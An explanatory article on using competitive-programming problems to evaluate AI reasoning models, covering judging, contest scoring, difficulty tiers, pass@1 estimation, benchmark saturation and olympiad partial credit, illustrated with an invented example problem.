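# Competitive-programming problems as a test of AI reasoning models: difficulty tiers, first-attempt pass rates and the reliability of automated judges

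## How a contest problem is set, judged and given to a model

In competitive programming, contestants work against the clock to write programs that solve short, precisely stated problems. An online judge compiles each submitted program, runs it on inputs the contestant has never seen, and returns a verdict such as Accepted or Wrong Answer. Since 2021, AI researchers have been giving the same problems to language models. They now use these problems mainly to test reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer.

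Contest problems appeal to evaluators largely for practical reasons. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points to "fully automated, pass-fail grading", which removes any argument about whether an answer deserves credit. New contests take place every week, so there are always problems more recent than a model's training data. People have also attempted the problems under known conditions, so evaluators can compare models with humans. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 beat, on average, 81.76% of the human contestants across 72 olympiad contests.

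### The parts of a problem

In Best Run, an invented example problem, a shop records its profit for each of *n* days, with losses as negative numbers. The program must print the largest total profit over any run of one or more consecutive days.

The input limits appear below the statement. The number of days, *n*, is at most 200,000, and each day's figure lies between minus one billion and one billion. The program has one second of running time and 256 megabytes of memory. Contestants read these numbers closely because they hint at which methods can work. A total in Best Run can reach 200 trillion, which is too large for the 32-bit integers that many programs use by default, and comparing every day with every other would take too long for 200,000 days.

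The problem setters also provide one or more example tests. For Best Run, the input 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, −6 should produce 5, the total for days three to five. Hidden tests decide the verdict, and good setters fill them with the largest permitted inputs and awkward special cases. The number of hidden tests varies widely. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) had about 17 tests per problem, while Zou and colleagues obtained an average of 60 per problem from olympiad organisers.

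Now consider three programs for Best Run.

The *running-total program* reads the days in order and tracks the best total for a run that ends today. That total is either today's profit alone or today's profit plus yesterday's best, whichever is larger. In the example, the totals are 3, −2, 4, 3, 5 and −1, and the program prints the largest, 5. It needs only a few operations per day.

The *all-runs program* computes the total of each possible run and prints the largest. Its logic is correct, but 200,000 days contain about 20 billion runs, and a typical machine performs perhaps a billion simple steps per second.

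The *zero-start program* also uses the running-total idea, but it mistakenly sets the best answer so far to 0 before it reads the first day. If every day brought a loss, it prints 0 when the correct answer is negative, because the statement requires a run of at least one day.

| Program | Output for 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, −6 | Output for −4, −2, −7 | 200,000 days | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running-total | 5 | −2 | well under a second | Accepted |
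| All-runs | 5 | −2 | many seconds | Time Limit Exceeded |
| Zero-start | 5 | 0 | well under a second | Wrong Answer |

All three programs pass the example test, and only the hidden tests distinguish them. A judge without a test made up only of losses would accept the program that starts at zero. Judges also return Compile Error for code that does not compile, Runtime Error for a program that crashes and Memory Limit Exceeded for one that uses too much memory.

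Some problems have more than one correct output, so a judge can't grade them by comparing each output with a single stored answer. If Best Run asked for the first and last day of the best run, two runs could tie, so the setters would supply a checker, a program that decides whether an output is valid. *CODEELO* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 30% of problems have no unique correct output. Jain and colleagues left such problems out of their benchmark.

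In an interactive problem, the judge withholds part of the input, and the contestant's program has to obtain it by sending queries to another program, the interactor. *InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hidden row of eight zeros and ones. The program may ask for the sum of any stretch of the row and must locate the third zero within a limited number of queries. A program for an interactive problem can also fail by sending too many queries, breaking the message format or waiting forever for a reply.

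### The contests and their scoring

Most of the problems in AI benchmarks come from five places, and each has its own idea of what a solved problem is worth.

Codeforces, an international site with frequent rounds, rewards speed. The Codeforces user djm03178 explains the rule for its standard rounds in a tutorial. A problem with initial score *x*, solved in minute *t* of a round lasting *d* minutes, after *w* rejected submissions, earns

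$$\max\left(0.3x,\; x-\left\lfloor \frac{120\,x\,t}{250\,d}\right\rfloor-50w\right).$$

A 1,000-point problem solved on the third try, ten minutes into a two-hour round, loses 40 points for time and 100 for the two failed tries. It earns 860 points, the same figure as in the original Codeforces rules. During the round the judge runs only a subset of the tests, called pretests, and afterwards it runs the full set. Contestants can also hack each other's programs during the round by submitting an input built to make a faulty program fail. For example, an input with a single day and a loss of 5 would make the zero-start program fail. A successful hack earns 100 points, and a contestant loses 50 for a failed one.

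AtCoder, a Japanese site, gives each problem a fixed number of points, ranks contestants by their total and breaks ties by time. LeetCode, which many programmers use to prepare for job interviews, scores its weekly contests in much the same way.

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams. Under its *Contest Rules* for a regional round, the team that solves the most problems wins. Ties go to the team with the lowest total time, which includes a 20-minute penalty for each rejected attempt at a problem the team later solved.

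The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school pupils, gives partial credit. Under the 2025 IOI rules, each task is worth 100 points, which the setters divide among subtasks. A program's score on a subtask is normally its lowest score on any test in that subtask. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per task and keep their best score on each subtask across all submissions. According to IOI's *Grading Environment*, the example tests at the 2026 olympiad form a subtask worth zero points.

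This difference matters when comparing scores. If an olympiad set Best Run with a 30-point subtask for at most 1,000 days, the all-runs program would have only about half a million runs to add up in that subtask. It would earn the 30 points, whereas the same program would earn nothing at an ICPC contest.

### From prompt to score

An evaluation run begins with a prompt, and Zheng and colleagues gave every model the same one. They told the model it was a competitive programmer, asked for a solution in C++, and drew attention to the time and memory limits in the problem statement. They also asked the model to put its program in a marked code block so that software could find it.

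The model then writes its answer, and reasoning models write a lot. In the same tests, OpenAI's o4-mini-high produced an average of about 24,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) per problem. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before it answers, produced about 2,100. The evaluators' software extracts the program from the answer and ignores the rest. A model that explains the running-total idea correctly gets no credit for the explanation if its program starts the best total at 0.

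Evaluators then run the program in one of two ways. Li and colleagues ran every program on their own machine, in an isolated environment with a fixed compiler, two processor cores and 4 gigabytes of memory. Quan and colleagues wrote a bot that submitted each program to Codeforces and read back the verdict. This method used the site's own tests, checkers and hardware, so a program near the time limit ran under the same conditions as a human contestant's.

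Judging solutions locally requires the hidden tests, which some sites don't publish in full. Jain and colleagues could take AtCoder's tests directly, but LeetCode does not release its tests and Codeforces cuts long ones short, so they had GPT-4 Turbo write programs that generate test inputs. Submitting solutions to the site avoids this problem, but the site has to allow it and be able to handle the volume. Li and colleagues note that Codeforces prohibits automated submissions and limits the rate of submissions, so they submitted only a small sample there by hand to check their own judge.

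The last step turns verdicts into a score. Suppose a model writes ten candidates for Best Run, of which six use the running total, three start at zero and one adds up all runs. The judge accepts only the six that use the running total, so the model's success rate on this problem is 0.6. Evaluators call the average of these rates over all problems pass@1. Jain and colleagues computed pass@1 this way, with ten candidates per problem.

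Most benchmarks require a program to pass every test. APPS, an early benchmark, also gave credit for the share of tests passed, so a faulty program could score highly. If one hidden test in 20 contained only losses, for example, the zero-start program would score 95%.

### The settings behind a score

Two teams can test the same model on the same problems and publish different scores without either making a mistake. A score is hard to interpret unless the evaluators state at least the programming language, token budget, temperature, tools and number of candidate solutions.

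Quan and colleagues asked several models to write solutions in C++ and then in Python. Every model earned a higher rating in C++, which runs faster and so fits more easily within the time limits. When free to choose, nearly all the models wrote Python more than 95% of the time, whereas 201 of the 250 human submissions the researchers sampled were in C++. Benchmarks have not settled on one language. Vals AI, an evaluation company, requires Python in its run of *LiveCodeBench* (2026).

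The token budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may generate for one problem, including its reasoning. A model that reaches this limit while still reasoning may not produce a program. *ProBench* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) set the limit at each model's default context length minus the length of the prompt. Many models also have a setting for how much they reason, which can matter as much as the choice of model. In Zou and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B beat about 60% of human contestants at its standard setting and about 73% at its high setting.

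Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. A model's candidate solutions to a problem tend to vary more at higher temperatures. Jain and colleagues used a temperature of 0.2, Li and colleagues used 0.8, and Yang and colleagues kept each model's default.

Tools change the task. With a terminal, a model can compile its program, run the example tests and fix any failures before it answers, as a human contestant would. With web search, it may find a published solution to an old problem.

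To interpret the number of candidates, a reader also needs to know how the evaluators used them. Jain and colleagues averaged over ten. Zou and colleagues drew eight and kept the one with the highest score. Quan and colleagues allowed up to eight attempts and deducted points for failures before the first success, as Codeforces does. The model with six good candidates out of ten for Best Run scores 0.6 under the averaging rule, but it solves the problem if evaluators keep the best of any eight of those candidates.

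### From HumanEval to LiveCodeBench Pro

Benchmarks have changed as models caught up with them. OpenAI's HumanEval (2021) consisted of 164 short exercises, each to write a single function, and by 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 92% of them. APPS, also from 2021, gathered 10,000 problems from contest and practice sites, and CodeContests followed in 2022 with problems, solutions and tests from Codeforces. Both collections were fixed, so later models could have seen the problems in training. In March 2024 Jain and colleagues responded with LiveCodeBench, which gave each of its 511 problems a release date and kept adding new ones, so that evaluators could test a model only on problems newer than the model. CodeElo, which Quan and colleagues released in January 2025, added Codeforces' own verdicts and a rating on the human scale. The best of its 33 models, OpenAI's o1-mini, reached 1578, ahead of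 nearly 90% of human participants. For LiveCodeBench Pro, in June 2025, Zheng and colleagues dropped LeetCode's problems as too easy and too likely to appear in training data, and drew 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC, the IOI and similar contests. No model they tested solved any problem in the hardest tier. On the older LiveCodeBench, as run by Vals AI, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o solved 43.44% of the problems, and by September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 90.52%. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

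## What easy, medium and hard mean

LiveCodeBench and LiveCodeBench Pro both label their problems easy, medium or hard, but the labels mean different things. *BenchEvolver* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 80 problems that LiveCodeBench labels hard. The two models solved 57 of them so consistently that the paper classed those problems as saturated, meaning too easy to tell strong models apart. On LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems, the slightly older GPT-5.2 solved one of 17 in one set and three of 13 in another. Readers need to know how the evaluators measured difficulty and set the cutoffs between tiers to interpret a tier's score.

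### Three measures of difficulty

LeetCode labels each problem Easy, Medium or Hard. Evaluators can use these labels directly. *PerfArena* (2026), for example, takes 33 LeetCode problems at each level. The labels are coarse, and no common scale relates LeetCode's Hard to a hard problem on another site.

Codeforces instead computes a numerical rating for each problem after a contest, using the same scale as for contestants. A contestant whose rating equals the problem's had a 50% chance of solving it during the contest. If Codeforces had used Best Run, the example problem about a shop's daily profits, and half of the contestants rated near 1100 had solved it, its rating would be about 1100. The rating also depends on the conditions of the contest. If Best Run had come last in a long round, few people might have had time for it, and its rating could have been higher.

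Evaluators can also measure difficulty by how often models fail, without using human results. *BenchEvolver* had several models attempt each problem multiple times and rated a problem harder if the average success rate was lower. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a test of models working at a command line, pooled 30 trials per task from six models to sort tasks into tiers. It called a task easy if at least 66.7% of the trials succeeded, hard if fewer than 33.3% did, and medium in between.

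Counting model failures is a good way to find problems on which models' scores differ. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which tests models on software engineering tasks, has a hard tier of 51 tasks that researchers chose using model failures and an expert audit. OpenAI's Astra and Google's Gemini tied on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solved 46 of the hard ones, while Gemini solved 30.

The drawback is that the result depends on which models' failures are counted. *BenchEvolver* used Gemini 3.1 Pro to rewrite hard LiveCodeBench problems into new variants, and kept those on which GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than on the originals. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 83.7% of the originals and Qwen 3.7 Max solved 74.4%, but on the variants DeepSeek solved only 23.2% and Qwen solved 58.6%.

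Luck also affects the tiers when researchers classify problems as hard because a model failed them. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each of 100 problems, it would fail about 50 on its first attempt, and those would make up the hard tier. On a second attempt it would solve about 25 of them, so its score on the hard tier would rise from 0 to about 50% without any change in the model.

### Where the cutoffs fall

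Even teams that use Codeforces ratings divide the scale into tiers at different points. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (Jha and Jha, June 2026) sets much lower boundaries than LiveCodeBench Pro, and CodeElo's are lower still.

| Source | Easy | Medium | Hard | A problem rated 1350 | A problem rated 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues (LiveCodeBench Pro) | up to 2000 | above 2000, up to 3000 | above 3000 | easy | easy |
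| Jha and Jha | 800–1400 | 1401–1900 | 1901–3500 | easy | hard |
| Quan and colleagues (CodeElo) | 800 to below 1000 | 1000 to below 1300 | 1300–3500 | hard | hard |

A problem rated 1950 is easy in LiveCodeBench Pro and hard in the other two because the teams had different solvers in mind. Zheng and colleagues based LiveCodeBench Pro's tiers on world-class contestants, who can typically solve an easy problem in about 15 minutes with textbook techniques. Medium problems combine two or more established algorithms with some mathematical reasoning, and more than 99.9% of participants fail to solve the hard ones.

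Most people can't solve the hardest problems in that easy tier. A rating of 1992 puts a contestant in the top 2.3%. Under the Elo formula, someone rated 1400 has an even chance of solving the hardest of Jha and Jha's easy problems, but only about a 3% chance of solving a problem rated 2000.

Jha and Jha based their tiers on Codeforces user ranks, so their hard tier begins roughly at the rank of Candidate Master. Quan and colleagues, who were testing models from late 2024, put every problem rated 1300 or higher in the hard tier. Even with this lower threshold, all the models except o1-mini and QwQ-32B-Preview struggled to solve any hard problems.

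Problems within a single tier can also vary widely in difficulty. Jha and Jha's hard tier spans 1,600 rating points, so a contestant with an even chance of solving its easiest problems would have about one chance in 10,000 of solving its hardest. Two samples of problems from this tier could therefore produce very different scores for the same model.

### Results by tier, 2025 and 2026

LiveCodeBench Pro has the most demanding tiers of the three. Its 584 problems have an average rating of 1827, and a team of olympiad medalists labelled them by topic. In results Zheng and colleagues published in June 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 83.1% of the easy problems, 53.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. The first two percentages match 59 and 38 problems solved out of 71, so these results seem to cover only part of the collection.

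All 20 models scored zero on the hard tier, so its results cannot be used to rank them. GPT-4o tied with o4-mini-high there, even though GPT-4o solved only 9.9% of the easy problems. A tier on which every model solved every problem would be no more useful for ranking.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, March 2026), a technical report from Nvidia, gives results by tier for newer models on LiveCodeBench Pro problems from the first and second quarters of 2025.

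| Model | Problems | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (high) | first quarter | 85.4% | 51.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | first quarter | 94.4% | 70.0% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | first quarter | 96.6% | 75.0% | 5.9% |
| o4-mini (high) | second quarter | 84.5% | 29.8% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | second quarter | 87.0% | 27.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | second quarter | 94.8% | 45.6% | 7.7% |
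| GPT-5.2 (high) | second quarter | 91.8% | 59.6% | 23.1% |

By then, scores on the easy tier were close to the maximum, and small models had caught up. Nemotron-Cascade 2 has 30 billion parameters and uses only 3 billion of them at a time, yet it did slightly better on the second quarter's easy problems than o4-mini, the leader of June 2025. The medium tier had become the best at separating strong models.

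Scores on the hard tier were no longer zero, but the percentages look more precise than they are. They are consistent with 17 hard problems in the first quarter and 13 in the second. If those counts are right, GPT-5.2's rise from 5.9% to 23.1% means it solved one problem in the first quarter and three in the second. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, so 23.1% is probably a low estimate of what the best models of December 2026 can do.

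Every model in the comparison did worse on medium problems from the second quarter than on those from the first, and o4-mini fell by 22 points. The later problems may lie higher in the band from 2000 to 3000, or the models may have seen more of the earlier problems in training. Either way, medium problems were not quite equally hard for the models in both quarters, even under a fixed cutoff.

The strongest models score close to 100% on all three of LeetCode's difficulty tiers. In November 2026 *PerfArena* reported acceptance rates for programs in seven languages. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both reached 100% on Easy and Medium problems, and on Hard ones they reached 99% and 97%. Hard problems still distinguish weaker models. GPT-5.4 mini fell from 99% on Easy problems to 73% on Hard ones.

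### Why pass rates by topic can mislead

Evaluators often break scores down by topic as well, to find out what a model is good at. But some topics consist mostly of difficult problems.

Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with two topics. In a two-pointers problem, the program moves two positions along a list, such as the start and end of a run, instead of trying every pair. A segment tree is a data structure that stores results for stretches of a list, so a program can change one entry and update the answer quickly. Best Run would need a segment tree if the shop corrected its past figures 200,000 times and wanted the new best run after each correction.

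| Topic | Average problem rating | o4-mini-high's pass@1 | o4-mini-high's rating on the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pointers | 1777 | 75% | 1923 |
| Segment tree | 2629 | 37% | 2495 |

The last column, which allows for the difficulty of the problems, rates o4-mini-high higher on segment trees than on two pointers, although its pass rate on two pointers was twice as high. A human contestant rated 1923, the model's level on two pointers, would solve about 2% of problems rated 2629. The model solved 37% of the segment-tree problems, which average that rating. The ratings are rough because the whole benchmark has only 22 two-pointers problems and 38 segment-tree problems, but a gap of more than 500 points is hard to explain by chance alone.

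Jha and Jha dealt with the same problem by balancing their sample. They sorted Codeforces problems into seven topics and three tiers and took 15 from each of the 21 combinations, 315 in all. Without this step, the effects of topic and difficulty would have been hard to separate. Dynamic programming builds an answer from the answers to smaller cases, as the running-total program does for Best Run, and 1,100 of the 1,658 dynamic programming problems in their source collection are in the hard tier. Implementation problems mainly ask for careful coding of a procedure, and only 115 of the 958 in the collection are in the hard tier.

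The results show how much the balancing matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 60.0% of the balanced dynamic-programming problems and 64.4% of the implementation problems. At the same success rate within each tier, it would have solved about 39% of the dynamic-programming problems and about 82% of the implementation problems in the whole collection. The gap would have grown from about 4 points to about 43, and a reader might have concluded that the model could not do dynamic programming.

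### Do people and models find the same problems hard?

Tiers based on human ratings are useful for testing models only if models tend to fail on the problems that people fail on, and across wide bands of difficulty they do. In Jha and Jha's balanced sample, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 91.4% of easy problems, 70.5% of medium ones and 28.6% of hard ones, while GPT-4o solved 61.9%, 39.0% and 9.5%. Both models did worse at each step up in difficulty in all seven topics.

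The percentages themselves are a poor guide to what current models can do. Jha and Jha allowed 2,048 tokens of output per problem, whereas o4-mini-high used about 24,000 on average in LiveCodeBench Pro. The prompt also required a written plan and a proof before the code, so Claude sometimes ran out of tokens before finishing its program. GPT-4o scored 46.0% overall when the prompt asked for code alone, against 36.8% when it also required the plan and proof. On the other hand, the researchers ran each program on at most three public tests, which makes it easier for a faulty program to pass. The fall in scores from tier to tier is more trustworthy, because LiveCodeBench Pro found the same pattern while giving models far more room for reasoning.

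*Idea First, Code Later* (2026) measured human difficulty more directly. Annotators rated how hard each of 83 contest problems was to understand, and models also often did worse on the problems rated harder.

The agreement weakens among problems with similar ratings. A model's rating on a topic already accounts for how hard people found the problems, so a model that struggled with the same things as people would have roughly the same rating in every topic. Zheng and colleagues found that human contestants have fairly similar ratings across topics, but models do not.

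They sorted topics by what a solution mainly requires:

- Knowledge-heavy problems, such as those on segment trees, become much easier for someone who knows the right technique and has code for it ready.
- Logic-heavy problems, such as those in combinatorics and dynamic programming, need a long and careful derivation.
- Observation-heavy problems, such as those on games or greedy methods (which always take the choice that looks best at the moment), depend on one insight, after which the program is short.

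Most models did well on topics that rely on knowledge or logic, but had ratings below 1500 on games, greedy methods and other topics that rely on observation. The strongest model, o4-mini-high, reached 2495 on segment trees and only about 1500 on interactive problems. Two problems rated 2000 would be in the same difficulty tier, but by the Elo formula the model would have about a 95% chance of solving one on segment trees and about a 5% chance of solving an interactive one.

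A likely explanation is that people and models make different kinds of mistake. Zheng and colleagues examined 125 rejected programs by o3-mini and 125 by humans of similar rating. The model made 87 errors in the logic of the algorithm, against 53 for the humans, but only 15 in the logic of the implementation, against 40. A long and fiddly program takes people time and leads to slips, which raises the problem's rating, but it gives a model little trouble. A problem that needs one unusual idea and 20 lines of code may have a modest rating and still be too hard for the model.

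Results by contest division are similar. Codeforces runs separate rounds for contestants of different strength, and Zheng and colleagues calculated a rating for each model in each kind of round.

| Type of round | Intended contestants | o4-mini-high | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division 4 | up to 1400 | 2052 | 1695 | 1422 |
| Division 3 | up to 1600 | 2091 | 1834 | 1456 |
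| Educational | up to 2100 | 2235 | 1838 | 1333 |
| Division 2 | up to 1900, sometimes 2100 | 2174 | 1433 | 1146 |
| Division 1 | 1900 and above | 2040 | 1402 | 1174 |
| Divisions 1 and 2 combined | everyone | 1840 | 1580 | 1111 |

The average rating drops by 345 points between Division 3 and the combined rounds. Ratings already account for problem difficulty, so each column would be roughly level if human ratings captured what is hard for a model. Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to the stronger divisions requiring original observations, while the lower divisions and educational rounds use more standard patterns. The decline is uneven, though, and o4-mini-high did best in educational and Division 2 rounds.

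Problem setters may be widening the gap on purpose. Over the period Zheng and colleagues studied, o4-mini-high's rating fell from above 2300 to around 1900 in the latest contests. They suggest that setters had begun to choose tasks that exploit models' weaknesses, to limit cheating with AI.

This profile of strengths does not necessarily apply to newer models. Greedy problems were GPT-4o's weakest topic in Jha and Jha's sample, at 28.9%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 64.4% of them, about the same as its overall rate. Claude's results across all seven topics ranged from 60.0% to 68.9%, a difference of four problems out of 45. Jha and Jha relied on Codeforces' own topic tags, which any user with an accepted solution can edit. Zheng and colleagues had their experts relabel every problem because they had found both honest mistakes and deliberate mislabelling, so poor labels may partly explain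 why Claude's results varied so little between topics.

In *PerfArena*, every model had its lowest acceptance rate on number theory, with one tie. These rates ranged from 24% for GPT-5.4 mini to 90% for GPT-6 Astra. Zheng and colleagues class number theory as logic-heavy, and the models of 2025 did well on logic-heavy problems. But *PerfArena* has only three number-theory problems, too few to show that models are weak at the topic in general.

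*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) trained probes, which are simple linear formulas, to predict a problem's difficulty from a model's internal activations. On Codeforces problems with human ratings, the best probe reached a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. On school mathematics problems whose difficulty scores came from other models' attempts, the best probe reached only 0.58. This comparison is weak evidence because the two sets also differ in subject. It is consistent with the other evidence that human difficulty and model difficulty are related but distinct.

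### Saturation

The strongest models fail so few problems on Jain and colleagues' LiveCodeBench that their scores are hard to tell apart. Vals AI's ranking, last updated on September 1, 2026, had 143 entries, and the top 20 scored between 86.77% and 90.52%. With about a thousand problems, chance alone can move a score by a point or two, so much of the order among those 20 is noise.

Further down, the list doesn't match the models' results on other tests. According to Vals AI, GPT-5 Mini scored 86.61%, ahead of its successors GPT-5.5 (85.30%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (82.60%). The older o3 also beat GPT-5.6 Sol, with 83.91%. GLM 5.2 scored 69.50%, well below GLM 4.7's 82.23%.

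Gaps of this size are too large for chance alone, but they probably don't reflect programming skill. GPT-5.6 Sol had 98%, 100% and 99% of its programs accepted on LeetCode's three levels in *PerfArena*. In the Vals AI run it used about 3,800 tokens per problem, compared with about 6,300 for GPT-5 Mini, so a setting that led it to reason less may explain part of the difference. When models can solve nearly every problem, such settings, formatting errors and faulty tests cause a larger share of the remaining failures.

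Models saturate the tiers one at a time, starting with the easy one. Vals AI describes models as near-perfect on LiveCodeBench's easy problems, good on the medium ones and struggling on the hard ones. It also found that models that do well on medium problems tend to do well on hard ones, while success on easy problems is a weaker predictor. This is to be expected when nearly all models score close to the maximum on easy problems.

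One remedy is to rebuild the benchmark from problems that models still fail. *BenchEvolver* combined 64 of its rewritten problems with 27 difficult originals to make LiveCodeBench-Plus, keeping only problems that its panel of eight models solved between 5% and 75% of the time. Scores in June 2026 ran from 27.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 62.6% for GPT-5.5, a spread wide enough to rank models again. The 75% limit guaranteed that the panel's average would be well below 100%, so the low scores do not mean that the models had become worse at contest problems in general.

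### How the mix of tiers sets the headline score

Most announcements give one number for a whole benchmark. That number is a weighted average,

$$S = w_E\,p_E + w_M\,p_M + w_H\,p_H,$$

where each *p* is the model's pass rate on the easy, medium or hard tier and each *w* is that tier's share of the problems. The weights come from whoever chose the problems, and they vary a great deal. The experiments in *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (2026) used 131 LiveCodeBench problems from February to April 2025, of which 31 were easy, 39 medium and 61 hard. *PerfArena* has equal numbers at each level. The first-quarter problems of LiveCodeBench Pro lean the other way, with about 89 easy, 60 medium and 17 hard.

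To see the effect, take GPT-5.2's results on those first-quarter problems, 96.6%, 75.0% and 5.9%, and change only the weights.

| Easy, medium and hard problems | GPT-5.2's headline score |
|---|---|
| 89, 60 and 17 (the actual mix) | 79.5% |
| equal numbers | 59.2% |
| 31, 39 and 61 | 47.9% |

The same model with the same abilities could score anywhere from 48% to 80%.

Companies often publish only the combined figure for LiveCodeBench Pro. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* describes a single pass@1 over the problems from the second quarter of 2025, averaged over four attempts in C++. Meta chose that quarter because it was the most recent with complete hidden tests. In the version that Yang, Liu and colleagues used, about 97 of the 167 problems are easy and 13 are hard. A model that solved all the easy problems and no others would score 58%. The combined figure barely reflects progress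 on the hard problems, since going from solving none of them to solving all of them would add only 8 points.

Which model ranks first can depend on the mix of easy, medium and hard problems. On the second-quarter problems, GPT-5.2 leads Gemini 3 Pro 75.4% to 71.3% overall because it is far ahead on medium problems, although Gemini is 3 points better on easy ones. If 90% of the problems had been easy and the rest medium, Gemini would have led 89.9% to 88.6%.

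## First-attempt success and its uncertainty

A pass rate is an estimate from a limited number of problems and programs. Evaluators usually publish it as pass@1, a name they use for several different measurements.

### The definition and the estimator

For a given model and settings, let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the judge accepts a single candidate for problem *i*. Pass@1 is the average of these probabilities over the benchmark's *N* problems:

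$$\text{pass@1}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i.$$

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that Codex, an early OpenAI model trained on code, had a 90% chance of solving one HumanEval problem with a single program, a 17% chance for a second problem and a 0.5% chance for a third. On a benchmark of just these three problems, its pass@1 would be the average of those probabilities, 35.8%. A run with one program per problem could not score exactly 35.8%, because it would solve one problem about 76% of the time, two about 16% and none about 8%.

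Evaluators estimate each of these probabilities as *c*/*n*, where *n* is the number of candidate programs and *c* is the number the judge accepts. If the judge accepts three of ten programs, the estimate is 30%.

The same ten candidates can also estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* candidates is correct. The obvious method is to draw exactly *k* and see whether any passes, but then each problem contributes only a 0 or a 1, and the score varies a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues draw more candidates than they need and compute, for each problem,

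$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

then average over the problems. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* candidates that contain no accepted program. With *n* = 10 and *c* = 3, there are 252 ways to choose five candidates, and 21 of them use only the seven rejected programs. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. For *k* = 1 the formula gives *c*/*n*, which is 30% again.

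Chen and colleagues show that the simpler formula 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)ᵏ, which gives 83% here, is biased. Suppose each candidate has a 50% chance of passing, so that the true pass@2 is 75%, and evaluators draw two candidates. They will see zero, one or two accepted programs with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. For these outcomes, the simpler formula gives 0%, 75% and 100%, for a probability-weighted average of 62.5%, while the unbiased estimator gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which average 75%.

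The shortcut is far less accurate when applied to a benchmark's average pass rate. Codex had a pass@1 of 28.8% on HumanEval, so the shortcut predicts a pass@10 of about 97%. The measured figure was 46.8%, because ten tries rarely help on a problem that the model has almost no chance of solving.

Pass@1 also depends on the sampling temperature. For one version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because varied candidates help only when the model gets several attempts. Evaluators who compute both scores from one batch of candidates, all sampled at the same temperature, will probably understate at least one.

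### Three measurements with one name

Some evaluators run the model once per problem. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) defines pass@1 as the share of problems for which the generated program passes every hidden test. It presents this as the estimator above with *k* = 1, although the two agree only if *n* is also 1.

Others average over several candidates, as Jain and colleagues and Meta did. According to *PythonSaga* (2024), the developers of StarCoder used 200 candidates for open-source models and 20 for models they reached through an API. Averaging over 200 candidates estimates the same first-attempt pass rate as a single run, but with less random variation.

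The third measurement differs because the model gets help before it submits. In *CP-Agent*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets a model test its ideas with short programs and check its draft on the example tests and on further tests that the system generates. The system also gives the model lessons saved from older problems. The model then submits one program per problem to the hidden tests. On 167 LiveCodeBench Pro problems, DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat had a pass@1 of 25.8% alone and 48.5% inside this system, equivalent to 43 and 81 problems solved.

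The model's parameters were the same in both cases. The second figure is a fair measure of first submissions, but it measures the model and its tools together, so it shouldn't be compared with the scores of models that had to write a program without running any code.

### What counts as solved

Like most benchmarks, *RefineRL* (2026) counts a problem as solved only if the program passes all the hidden tests. According to Chen and colleagues, *APPS* reported the share of tests passed only because it gave a steadier number when very few programs passed them all. They do not use that measure in their own results.

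Olympiad subtasks give more meaningful partial credit because each is a simpler version of the whole problem. LiveOIBench, Zou and colleagues' benchmark, includes the 2024 IOI task Nile. The program must find the cheapest way to ship up to 100,000 artifacts in boats that carry one or two each. Two artifacts may share a boat only if their weights differ by at most *D*, and the program must answer up to 100,000 queries with different values of *D*.

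| Subtasks of Nile | Restriction | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | at most five queries, in most cases with further limits | 67 |
| 6 | every artifact costs 2 alone and 1 in a shared boat | 15 |
| 7 | none | 18 |

A program that computes the answer to every query from scratch can be fast enough for five queries but too slow for 100,000. It scores 67 points out of 100, but zero under the rule that a program must pass every test.

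Suppose a second candidate answers all 100,000 queries in time but works only when every artifact has the same costs. It earns 32 points in total for subtasks 3 and 6, which both have this restriction. Zou and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring candidate, so the model gets the first candidate's 67 points. The IOI combines a contestant's best subtask scores, so a person who submitted both programs would get 82.

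The choice between points and full solutions can also change the order of the models.

| Model | Tasks fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (high) | 52.8% | 49.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.8% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.5% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.7% | 32.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.1% | 38.3% |

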